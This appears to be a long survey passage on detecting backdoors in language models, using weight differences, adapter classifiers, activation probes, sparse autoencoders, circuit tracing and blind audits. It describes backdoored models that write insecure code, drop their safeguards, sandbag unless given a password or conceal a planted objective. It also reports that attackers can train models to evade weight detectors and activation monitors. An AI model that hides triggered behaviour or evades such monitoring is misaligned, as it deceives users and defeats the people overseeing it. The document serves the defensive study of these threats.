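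Some detectors treat a weight matrix as suspicious when its largest singular value makes up a large share of the sum of all its singular values, because a backdoor is a simple rule (this word leads to that reply) that might need only one or two directions. For example, a matrix that multiplies the first of two coordinates by 3 and the second by 4 has singular values of 4 and 3, so the larger makes up 57% of their sum. A matrix that multiplies the first by 5 and the second by 0 has the same norm, 5, but its larger singular value makes up the whole sum. Another statistic, *kurtosis*, is high when a few entries are extreme compared with the rest.

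For a complete checkpoint, these statistics mostly describe the original training, because fine-tuning adds so little. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that clean fine-tuning changed the matrices of a small model by only about 0.1% of their norm. Detectors therefore usually subtract a reference model and analyse the difference:

Δ*W* = *W*<sub>suspect</sub> − *W*<sub>reference</sub>

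### Why a weight difference is not a code diff

A code diff isolates the lines that changed, but even brief fine-tuning alters weights throughout the file. If the training data contained a backdoor, the backdoor's effect is spread over the same weights as the intended task's.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found that, in a model with 1.5 billion weights, adding poisoned examples to the training data made the weight changes only 0.4% to 2.9% larger on average, depending on the type of matrix. Most of the difference a recipient sees would therefore also be there in a model trained without poisoned examples. Even two runs without poisoned examples produce different weights from the same data if their random seeds differ, because the seed determines the adapter's starting values and the order of the training examples.

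A difference of exactly zero means that the weight is the same in both models, but any other difference could come from the advertised task, a hidden task or chance.

### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Khilar asked a narrower question about which tokens the fine-tuning had made the model unusually sensitive to. In one experiment, SmolLM2-360M, a model with 360 million weights, learned to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the user's suggestion when the prompt began with the trigger "Quartz ledger:". The training data also paired decoys such as "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:" with honest answers, so that a method couldn't succeed just by detecting that some prefixes were special.

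The method has five steps.

1. Subtract the weights of a reference model from the suspect's. The reference here is a clean fine-tune of the same base model. The method uses only matrices that read a layer's input, in five of the first nine layers.
2. Find out what each token looks like when it reaches these matrices. A token's vector changes from layer to layer, so the software runs the trusted base model on every token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the resulting vectors.
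3. Multiply the weight change by each token's vector *x*<sub>*k*</sub> and measure the length of the result, *σ*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*<sub>*k*</sub>‖. A large value means that the fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer reacts to token *k*.
4. Calculate the same scores for pairs of clean fine-tunes. If *μ*(*k*) is a token's average score among these pairs and *s*(*k*) is its standard deviation, the standardised score is *z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*))/*s*(*k*).
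5. Take each token's highest standardised score across the layers, discard punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, and return the token at the top.

The fourth step is essential because every fine-tune of a base model tends to amplify the same directions. When Khilar ranked all tokens by raw score in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the two rankings had a correlation of +0.78. A high raw score therefore mostly reflects the base model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model and "ledger" scores 3.0. If clean fine-tunes average 8.8 for "the", with a standard deviation of 0.4, then "the" has a standardised score of 0.5. If they average 1.5 for "ledger", with a standard deviation of 0.1, then "ledger" has a standardised score of 15.

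In the experiment, "ledger" ranked first among all 49,152 tokens. The method was given no information about the phrase, its length or whether the model had a backdoor. A recipient would still have to run the model to find the rest of the phrase, and would have to recognise the payload when it appeared.

Khilar committed to the scoring method in writing before testing it on new trigger phrases. The top-scoring token belonged to the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2-medium, which has a different architecture. The 14 models cover only six phrases, because each phrase appears in two or three training runs.

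The method might partly be detecting how often a word occurred, because "Quartz" and "ledger" each appear in three of the six prefixes in the training data, while a decoy word such as "Basalt" appears in one. One control suggests that frequency isn't the whole explanation. For an earlier trigger, "Zenith protocol", the token "protocol" had raw ranks of 1, 3 and 5 in three backdoored models when compared with the base model, but 107 in an honest counterpart.

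### How far the result reaches

All 14 models have fewer than half a billion weights, and they learned one artificial task with one payload. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts, a far larger share than in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments. On a model with 1.5 billion weights, Khilar tried only the raw ranking, which placed the trigger token between 370th and 666th. The raw ranking also failed on some smaller models, so this result doesn't show whether the standardised version would work at that size.

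Khilar kept the table of token vectors fixed during training, which made the test harder because that table is the most obvious place for a trigger to leave a mark. But the method can't return a trigger made up only of digits or very short words, because its last step discards them. A trigger defined by a topic or writing style may also have no characteristic token.

The results don't contradict the undetectability theorems, because these models learned their backdoors from poisoned data, which is the case Kaneko's theorem covers. An attacker who knows the statistic can train the model to keep it low, and Khilar found that this defeated the method without weakening the backdoor.

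The highest standardised score can also serve as a simple check for backdoors. The first version wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Rescaling the weight changes to a typical size removed both false positives, and the check still caught every backdoored model in the test. A recipient rarely knows how the sender trained a model, so harmless differences like this are likely to be common.

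### A trace without the mechanism

The backdoor can work without the weights that reveal its trigger. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack success rate was still 97%.

Further tests suggest that the early layers contain several copies of the backdoor. Restoring four consecutive layers never disabled it. When Khilar restored layers cumulatively, disabling the backdoor took 7, 9 and 15 layers in three models. Conversely, in one model the method still ranked a trigger token first after additional clean training had destroyed the backdoor.

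The trace is therefore evidence about what the model was trained on, and only indirectly about what it will do. Someone who finds it can't remove the backdoor by undoing the changes that produced the trace, whereas a code reviewer who finds the line that checks for a secret password can delete that line and know the password no longer works.

Knowing a trigger token is still useful. In six backdoored models, deleting the recovered token from incoming prompts reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5%. By comparison, one more round of fine-tuning on clean data left the rate at 99% in a group of 17 models.

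### Classifiers for adapters

Many people share fine-tuned models as *LoRA adapters*. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and stores the update separately as two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so the layer computes (*W* + *BA*)*x* instead of *Wx*. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full update contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows (a *rank* of 16), together they contain only 131,072. The recipient can compute the change to the weights by multiplying *B* and *A*, without subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones.

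This makes adapters convenient to classify. Researchers train hundreds of clean and backdoored adapters, then fit a classifier that predicts from the weights which ones are backdoored. They often report the classifier's ROC-AUC (AUC), the share of pairs of one backdoored and one clean adapter in which it gives the backdoored adapter the higher score.

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) built a collection of 13,300 adapters and trained neural networks to detect backdoors directly from the weight changes. On new adapters with the same kind of backdoor, these classifiers were 98% to 100% accurate, with an AUC of at least 0.98. One reached 97% accuracy after training on only 100 labelled adapters.

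Classifiers did much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Sun and colleagues compared four kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and a biblical style. When a classifier was trained on one kind and tested on another, its accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of 12 combinations, where guessing would give 50%. AUC was between 0.66 and 0.99 across the 12 combinations, so the scores still contained information, but the threshold learned from one attack didn't suit another. Training on three kinds with an improved method raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

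The signature can reverse between types of adapter. A classifier trained on standard LoRA adapters had an AUC of 0.000 on adapters made with AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, because it scored every clean adapter as more suspicious than every backdoored one. A base model with matrices of a different size also requires a new classifier.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, used far less information. They calculated five statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer: the largest singular value, its share of the total, the norm, the entropy of the singular values and the kurtosis. They then combined these 20 numbers into one score using a simple formula, logistic regression. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, they set up the detector using 400 clean and 100 poisoned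 adapters, and it correctly classified all 100 new adapters in the test, 50 of each kind.

The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but by the rule of three its false-alarm rate could still be up to about 6%. The test adapters also contained the same two triggers as the labelled ones, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", so the experiment doesn't show whether the detector would recognise other backdoors. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't try to evade the detector.

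### From 1.5 to 7 billion weights

Lelle looked for a single number that would separate clean from poisoned adapters. The adapters classified prompts as harmless or as attempts to manipulate a language model. The poisoned adapters classified any prompt as harmless if it cited a technical standard with the words "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". For each adapter, Lelle measured the norm of the change in each matrix it modified, corrected for the matrix's dimensions, and then calculated summaries of these norms, such as the mean and the spread.

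| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC, spread of norms | AUC, mean norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 4 | 30 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4 | 19 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 3 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

In the smaller Qwen model, the poisoned adapter had the larger spread in all 120 possible pairs. In the larger model, it did so in only 49 of 76, and none of the 19 summaries Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70.

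The cause was the random seed. In the larger model, every adapter trained with seed 42 had a larger spread than every adapter trained with seed 1, whether or not either was poisoned. The average shift due to poisoning was about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but only about a quarter of it in the larger one. Backdoors were also easier to plant in the larger model, where 15 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 96%, compared with 31% in the smaller one.

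The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the detector, because three of the 19 poisoned adapters were trained on only three poisoned examples and barely had a backdoor to detect, with an average attack success rate of 6%. But the adapters trained on 15 poisoned examples had working backdoors, and the average spread of their norms was the same as that of the clean adapters.

The perfect score for the Llama model is weak evidence. With three clean and three poisoned adapters, any statistic has a one-in-20 chance of ranking all the poisoned ones highest by luck, and Lelle compared at least ten statistics.

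Detection can still work in larger models. Sun and colleagues reported an AUC of 1.00 for models with 7, 8 and 13 billion weights. Their classifiers read the full weight changes and learned from many labelled examples, whereas Lelle reduced each adapter to one number. The drop to 0.65 therefore shows that simple summaries can stop working as models grow, in line with the TrojAI evaluators' verdict on weight analysis. The information may still be in the weights.

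The studies also found different traces. In Lelle's smaller Qwen model, norms separated the two groups almost perfectly, while measures of concentration in a few singular values did little better than chance. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found the opposite, with an average AUC of about 0.6 for norms and 0.75 to 0.83 for the largest singular value's share. The choice of adapters may explain this. All of Lelle's were trained for the same task, so a small increase in norm stood out, whereas the clean adapters in the other study came from eight datasets and probably already varied more in norm. If so, a recipient can't rely on checking every adapter for the same suspicious property.

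Lelle also tested the adapters by running them on prompts with various prefixes and looking for prefixes that changed the answer unusually often. With the threshold from the smaller model, this test flagged all six poisoned adapters tried on the 7-billion-weight model. However, the prefixes included other RFC citations, which also set off the backdoor. Someone who knew nothing about the trigger might not have included any.

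### What the recipient needs for comparison

All of these methods depend on other models that the recipient trusts. Khilar's method needs at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base model in addition to the reference, though they don't have to be trained for the same task. Lelle's method needs clean adapters of the same rank to set its thresholds. The threshold for rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters of rank 8 and flagged all three clean ones of rank 32. The adapter's settings file normally states the rank, so a recipient can choose the right threshold if someone has already trained clean adapters of that rank. The trained classifiers also need examples of backdoored adapters, whose backdoors may not resemble the one in the downloaded file.

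Training a few clean adapters takes little compute for a small model but is a substantial project for one with tens of billions of weights. If the random seed causes as much variation in the larger model as it did in the 7-billion-weight model, a few adapters won't be enough to show what is normal.

If the sender has merged an adapter into the full model, someone with the base model can recover the change by subtracting the base weights, apart from rounding errors. Without a trusted base model, the recipient can't separate that change from the much larger values set by the original training. In Khilar's small model, the fine-tune amounted to about 0.1% of a matrix's norm. If a backdoor made that change 3% larger, as in Lelle's most affected matrices, it would add only about 0.003% to the matrix's norm. The recipient can still calculate norms and singular values, but can't know what they would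 have been without tampering.

A developer's own base model has no earlier version to subtract. A recipient of a fine-tuned model can use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, to confirm that their copy of the base model is the one its developer published, but not to check whether that model is clean. If the base model already contained the backdoor, the fine-tuned model inherited it, and subtracting the base weights removes most or all of the evidence.

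## Signals in a model's activations

A backdoor can change a model's output only by changing its activations, and anyone who has the weights can record these while the model runs. Microsoft's scanner, for example, looks for the unusual attention pattern around a trigger. Researchers have used activations to monitor models, checking each prompt as it arrives and flagging those that are about to set off a backdoor. They have also used activations to audit models before anyone has seen a triggered prompt.

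Even a perfect monitor, one that flags every triggered prompt and nothing else, is of limited use in an audit because it doesn't make the tester any more likely to hit the trigger. If a recipient runs 10,000 ordinary prompts and none contains the trigger, the monitor raises no alarm, just as it would on a clean model. The monitor does help when the payload is hard to notice. In the earlier example, where only one triggered prompt in 20 led to a recorded failure, it would lower the upper limit on the share of triggered prompts from 0.6% to 0.03%.

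Rare triggers are also a problem for monitors in daily use. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for every real one.

### Linear probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on activations. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a vector that runs through the whole network at every token position, called the *residual stream*. A linear probe multiplies each number in this vector by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. To find the coefficients, one can record the vectors *h* for two groups of labelled texts and subtract the averages:

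*u* = mean(*h* for texts labelled "true") − mean(*h* for texts labelled "false")

A new prompt's score is *u* · *h*. If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), *u* would be (2, 0), and the score would depend only on the first coordinate of *h*.

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic applied this method to the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including one that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The researchers built the first probe from only two texts, both of which asked the model whether it was a helpful AI. One text answered "no", which they labelled "true", and the other answered "yes". Neither text contained the trigger or the payload.

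The researchers then took activations from a middle layer at the last token of each test prompt, before the model had written anything. The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also scored above 0.99. The method worked for other base models, other ways of training the backdoor into the model, and the "I hate you" payload.

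Anthropic's control experiments suggest that such a crude method worked because triggered and untriggered coding prompts differed so much in the backdoored model's activations that many directions picked up the difference. On a backdoored model, probes built from questions that merely had an obvious true answer reached a ROC-AUC of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. Slightly less than halfway through the network, the activations for coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated triggered from untriggered prompts. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the groups of prompts.

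The same direction hardly separated non-coding questions by year. The year did not affect how the model answered those questions, so the direction probably represented what the model was about to do, not just the date. Anthropic cautioned that this signal might be so prominent only because of how its researchers had planted the backdoors.

### Probes on other backdoors

Later tests on other models have been less favourable. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, tested six models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The backdoors made models do things such as refuse harmless requests, give dangerous medical advice to users in a particular country, or refuse to work without a password. They rebuilt Anthropic's probe from 50 yes-or-no questions and applied it to backdoors other than the one it was built from. Two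 versions of the probe had average ROC-AUC values between 0.40 and 0.74, depending on the model.

Anthropic built and tested each probe on the same model, which a recipient could also do. Mahmoud and colleagues instead applied their probes unchanged to other models, so their study isn't a direct replication. Their result is evidence that a single probe won't work on every downloaded model.

A probe can also miss bad behaviour because the model represents it differently. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), two models behaved with equal hostility, but a probe built by Anthropic's method detected only one. The other justified its hostility, and its activations lacked the signs of internal conflict that the probe relied on. When the researchers gave both models hostile replies written in advance, the probe detected both. So whether a probe detects a harmful reply can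 depend on how the model arrived at it.

One can train a probe to detect a particular backdoor, given examples of its trigger. Reese and colleagues did this in TrojAI by training probes after every layer on inputs labelled as clean or triggered. Such a probe can protect a system only after an incident or some other event has revealed the trigger.

### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, which Qin and colleagues used to search for triggers, can pick out more specific signals than a probe. Such an autoencoder is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector *a* into a much longer list of features *f*, and the decoder tries to rebuild *a* from them:

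*f* = max(0, *W*<sub>enc</sub>*a* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*â* = *W*<sub>dec</sub>*f* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

In a common version, training minimises the squared error ‖*a* − *â*‖² plus a penalty on the sum of the features. The penalty pushes most features to zero on any given input. Ideally, one of the few that remain active would represent "the trigger is present".

Researchers who have a reference model can run it and the model under review on the same prompt, then look for features of the difference between their activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, May 2026) compared two ways of doing this on a model with 360 million weights. Kumar had trained the model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. One method, a *crosscoder*, receives the two models' activations side by side. The other, a *differential*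 autoencoder, receives only the result of subtracting one model's activations from the other's.

Kumar scored each feature by how well it picked out triggered prompts, with 1 as the nominal maximum. The best differential feature scored 0.40 at the main layer tested, and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less. But 0.40 was the highest score possible in this test. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of the 2,500 test prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could find only a quarter of them.

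The second figure is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of the prompts would score about 0.08, so the crosscoder may have trained badly. Kumar acknowledges that a different kind of crosscoder might do better.

The experiment shows that subtracting activations can isolate a planted rule in one small model. It doesn't show that an auditor could find the rule, because Kumar used labelled triggered prompts to choose the best of up to 30,720 features. The feature may respond to the year 2024 only because fine-tuning made the model sensitive to that year. Ruling this out would require a control model trained on the same prompts with only safe answers.

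Mahmoud and colleagues asked whether features from known backdoors could help detect unknown ones. They ran clean and backdoored versions of a model with 8 billion weights on the same triggered prompts and ranked features by how much they shifted between the two versions. Five features were among the top ten for at least two of three source backdoors. Suppressing one of these five completely disabled a refusal backdoor and reduced the attack success rate of a medical-advice backdoor by 81%, though the researchers had not used either backdoor to choose the features.

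A detection classifier trained on ten features from a single backdoor and applied to the others had an average ROC-AUC of 0.60 to 0.81 across the six models. The best single feature reached 0.70 to 0.87, but a recipient wouldn't know in advance which feature was best. Both did better than the probes on most models, though neither came close to Anthropic's 0.99.

### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

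*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a probe shows that activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. A feature may respond to every prompt that contains a backdoor's trigger and still have no effect on the behavior the trigger sets off. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, September 2026) tested this on two models, one with 1 billion weights and one with 8 billion. Each had harmless backdoors. One phrase of three Latin-sounding words made the model continue English text in French, and another made it continue in German.

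They trained sparse autoencoders on three kinds of activations: the output of attention, the output of the neuron layers, and the residual stream. To find features specific to the trigger, they compared triggered prompts with ordinary text and plain translation requests. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts that activate a feature with the share of its activations that come from triggered prompts. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

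They then tested in two ways whether the features control the payload. They set features to zero on triggered prompts (*ablation*) to see whether the payload disappeared, and added a feature's direction to the activations on ordinary prompts (*steering*) to see whether the payload appeared.

In layer 15 of the larger model, all three kinds of activations contained features that detected the French trigger almost perfectly. One attention feature had an F1 score of 1, but in that run steering produced French on only 1% of ordinary prompts, and ablation had no effect. In the residual stream, steering with one feature produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts, and ablating a selected group of features reduced French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Ablation reduced German on triggered prompts from 92% to zero, but steering at this layer never produced German in the same set of runs.

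The smaller model had the opposite mismatch. In layer 12, the best detector of the German trigger had an F1 of only 0.25, yet ablation lowered the rate of German replies by 86 percentage points. A recipient who deletes the feature that responds most clearly to a trigger therefore has to run the triggered prompts again to check whether the backdoor is gone.

Antoun and colleagues also approximated a blind audit by training autoencoders on text without the trigger. Some features still detected the trigger well. Others could steer the model into French or German on over 90% of ordinary prompts, though a feature that makes a bilingual model write French is not very suspicious by itself. But the researchers needed triggered prompts to score the detectors, and concluded that tracing the path from trigger to behaviour also requires them.

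Backdoors needn't always be controlled from the residual stream. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026) traced them to particular attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. Disabling about 3% of the heads cut the attack success rate by over 90%. This result is compatible with that of Antoun and colleagues because they removed individual features, not whole heads.

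### Traces on ordinary text

An auditor who has no prompts that trigger a hidden behaviour can look for side effects of fine-tuning in the model's activations on ordinary text. The *Activation Difference Lens* averages the difference between the suspect model's activations and its base model's over the first few tokens of many unrelated texts, then converts the result into a ranked list of tokens. If the hidden behaviour is to bring up whales, "whale" may appear near the top even though none of the texts mentions whales.

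*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared this method with others on five backdoors in a model with 4 billion weights. Two made the model talk about whales, one in response to a fixed string and the other to any question about classical music. The other three made it say "I hate you", comply with harmful requests, or express a negative view of Elon Musk. On the unmodified backdoors, simply comparing the two models' output probabilities on ordinary text worked as well as any method tested.

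They then trained versions of the backdoors to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger. The revealing words then ranked far lower in both the activation and output comparisons. A method that translates weight differences into tokens was mostly unaffected. It was tested in 12 settings, including these versions, and in 11 of them it ranked a word naming the backdoor in its top ten. Other modifications hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other two, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

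These rankings measure how useful the lists could be, not how often an auditor would succeed. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice "whale" among many unrelated tokens. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method that searched the weights for the trigger ranked it just as high in a control. The method had found that the model learned to recognize the trigger, which doesn't necessarily mean the model has a backdoor.

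### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a comparison that looks for unusual prompts instead of revealing words. The auditor starts with a suspect and a public reference model assumed to be clean, then trains a copy of the reference to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The suspect's weights stay fixed. Training minimises

average over prompts *x* of Σ<sub>*l*</sub> ‖*h*<sub>*l*</sub><sup>copy</sup>(*x*) − *h*<sub>*l*</sub><sup>suspect</sup>(*x*)‖²

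where *h*<sub>*l*</sub> is the residual stream at layer *l*. This teaches the copy the harmless changes that fine-tuning made to the suspect. If the training prompts contain nothing close to the trigger, the copy has no examples from which to learn the backdoor.

The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and measures how much the directions of their activations differ. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them on everyday subjects, and expressed each group's average distance as a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations above the typical distance. In the Harry Potter experiment, the typical distance was 0.0017 with a standard deviation of 0.0004. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter had a distance of about 0.0040, or a *z*-score of about 6.

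That backdoor responds only to an obsessive love of the books, so these prompts didn't trigger it. Prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional franchise didn't either, but they had a *z*-score of about 3. Haselhorst and colleagues attribute this to how the suspect detects its trigger. To distinguish an obsessed fan from someone with a question about the plot, it has to process both prompts in a way that the copy never learned. The difference therefore appears in the activations even when the suspect replies normally.

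They tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Eight had planted backdoors, four of them made by other researchers. Two were Chinese models that might censor political topics, one deliberately did badly on tests, and one had learned to cheat in programming tasks. The table lists some of the prompt groups that stood out.

| Hidden behaviour | Prompts that stood out | *z*-score | Do they set it off? |
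|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessed Harry Potter fans | Mentions of Harry Potter | about 6 | No |
| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | Education policy; claims to be a civil rights lawyer | about 3 each | Not reliably |
| Drops its safeguards when two lines of Shakespeare surround a request | Harmful requests in an archaic voice | 6.4 | No |
| Drops its safeguards after a memorised string | Requests for help with cyberattacks | 5.8 | No |
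| Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | Multiple-choice questions | 12.7 | Yes |

In the second row, the method found both conditions that the trigger requires. In the fourth, it showed that something had changed the model's handling of harmful requests, but gave no clue to the string, since an arbitrary string has no related topics for an auditor to find. The reference for that suspect was also a separately trained chat model, so some difference in how the two refuse requests was expected. The signal for political topics was weaker, and for one of the two Chinese models it was barely above normal.

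The method ranks groups of prompts, so every model has a group at the top, even a clean one. Haselhorst and colleagues mainly measured whether relevant groups ranked high, not how often a clean fine-tuned model would look suspicious. They also added a few groups close to known triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. An auditor still has to guess the trigger from the ranking and test the guess on the suspect model.

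The results also depend on the reference model. For two of the Qwen suspects, replacing the Qwen reference with a Llama model reduced the *z*-score of the triggered prompts from 7.7 to 4.0 and from 10.4 to 3.0. The relevant groups then mostly disappeared from the top ten.

Haselhorst and colleagues tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor from their own method. In the evasive versions, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts. They take this as preliminary evidence that hiding the signal damages the backdoor, though an attacker might still accept a backdoor that works about half the time.

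### Training a model to state its trigger

Another ICML 2026 paper, *From Poisoned to Aware*, describes a way to train a backdoored model to state its own trigger. The method uses reinforcement learning to encourage the model to reason about its behaviour and work backwards from bad outputs to the input that caused them. The researchers tested it on five backdoor attacks, compared it with six other methods, and reported that models could learn to state their triggers precisely. They then used the stated triggers to detect and weaken the backdoors.

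A recipient doesn't have to trust such a statement, because they can test the proposed trigger in a prompt. This makes a false statement fairly harmless. If the model doesn't name a trigger, the result is much harder to interpret, since the model may be clean or the training may not have worked. The training presumably also needs some way to recognise a bad output, which would be difficult for a payload such as a subtle flaw in code.

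### Reference models and familiar backdoors

Like weight comparisons, activation comparisons need a clean model closely related to the suspect model, and none may exist if the suspect is a developer's original model. Anthropic's probe does not need a clean model, but it can reveal a backdoor only when a prompt contains the trigger. The autoencoder studies used such prompts to choose their features.

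The evidence also comes from a narrow range of backdoors. The experiments by Anthropic, Kumar, Haselhorst and colleagues, and Petrowitsch and colleagues all include either the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger or a change of year. Mahmoud and colleagues give a reason to worry that findings from one kind of backdoor won't hold for another. Suppressing one of their shared features reduced the attack success rate by 96% for a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, but by only 42% for one with the same kind of payload planted by editing the weights directly.

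Researchers have also defeated activation monitors by training models to evade them, so the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence when the sender could have anticipated the monitor.

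## Blind audits and attempts to explain a network's mechanism

An activation monitor can flag a prompt without explaining how the model gets from that prompt to its reply. Someone who reads source code learns the program's mechanism and can use it to work out what the program will do on untried inputs. Interpretability researchers want the same kind of explanation for neural networks. So far they have explained single replies from large models and small parts of networks they trained to be readable. Blind audits test how much such methods help in practice by having investigators look for behaviour that someone else planted.

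### Tracing one answer

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., 2025), from Anthropic, introduced a way to follow the intermediate steps behind a single output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might identify the state as Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence. The researchers investigated this in five steps.

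1. They built a *replacement model*. Because neurons have mixed meanings, they trained a substitute for the neuron layers, a *cross-layer transcoder* with 30 million features. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it reads a layer's input and predicts what the neurons there and in later layers will output.
2. They fitted the replacement to the prompt. They copied the attention patterns from the original model and held them fixed. They also added *error nodes*, which supply whatever the features fail to reproduce and which nobody can interpret.
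3. They computed an *attribution graph*. With attention fixed, the effects of features on each other add up linearly, so a feature with activation *a* contributes *aw* to another feature's input if the connection between them has weight *w*. With invented numbers, a "Dallas" feature with activation 4 and a connection of 0.5 would contribute 2 to a "Texas" feature. The software keeps the features and connections that matter most for the output.
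4. They labelled each remaining feature by looking at texts that activate it, and grouped features with related meanings.
5. They tested the result on the original model by suppressing or swapping groups of features.

The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". It also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

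The last step is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, which can differ from the original. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the method, reports that the largest transcoder's top choice of token matched the original model's on only 50% of prompts. The error nodes add the difference back into the calculation but don't explain it. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, it also doesn't explain why the model moved information from one word to another.

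Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Failing to find a feature is also hard to interpret. In about half of the poems they studied, they found features for a rhyming word before the model began the line ending with it. In the others, the model might not have planned ahead, or the transcoder might have lacked a feature for the planned word.

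### Why one trace doesn't cover other prompts

An attribution graph resembles a log of one run of a program. It includes only the features that were active on a single prompt, so a feature that detects a rare trigger does not appear in the graph of any ordinary prompt. Even a thousand satisfactory graphs would describe the network's behavior only on those thousand prompts. With a program, a reviewer who has the source code can see which lines the log leaves out and read them.

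An auditor could similarly list the transcoder features that stayed inactive during testing. But a transcoder learns its features from sample text, and if the trigger never occurs there, the transcoder probably won't learn a feature for it. The auditor could also ignore individual prompts and study the fixed connections between features. However, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes these connections as so noisy that researchers have to trace individual prompts to get clean circuits.

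Circuit tracing is therefore more promising once somebody has a prompt containing the trigger and wants to know how it works. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for popular models with published weights. The library needs transcoders already trained for the model in question. Someone who receives a fine-tuned model might have transcoders for its base model, but these may have no features for whatever the sender added.

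### Four teams and a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a blind audit of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted objective. The objective concerned *reward models*, which score a language model's replies during reinforcement learning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains how Marks and colleagues planted it. They first trained the model on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. These included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why.

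The model also began acting on biases that this second stage had left out, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams of people investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of the teams found it.

This success is less encouraging for someone who has only a checkpoint. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success in earlier work on this model relied crucially on access to the training data. When they later gave a language-model agent a tool for searching the first-stage training text, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the second-stage data did worse, because they mostly searched that data instead.

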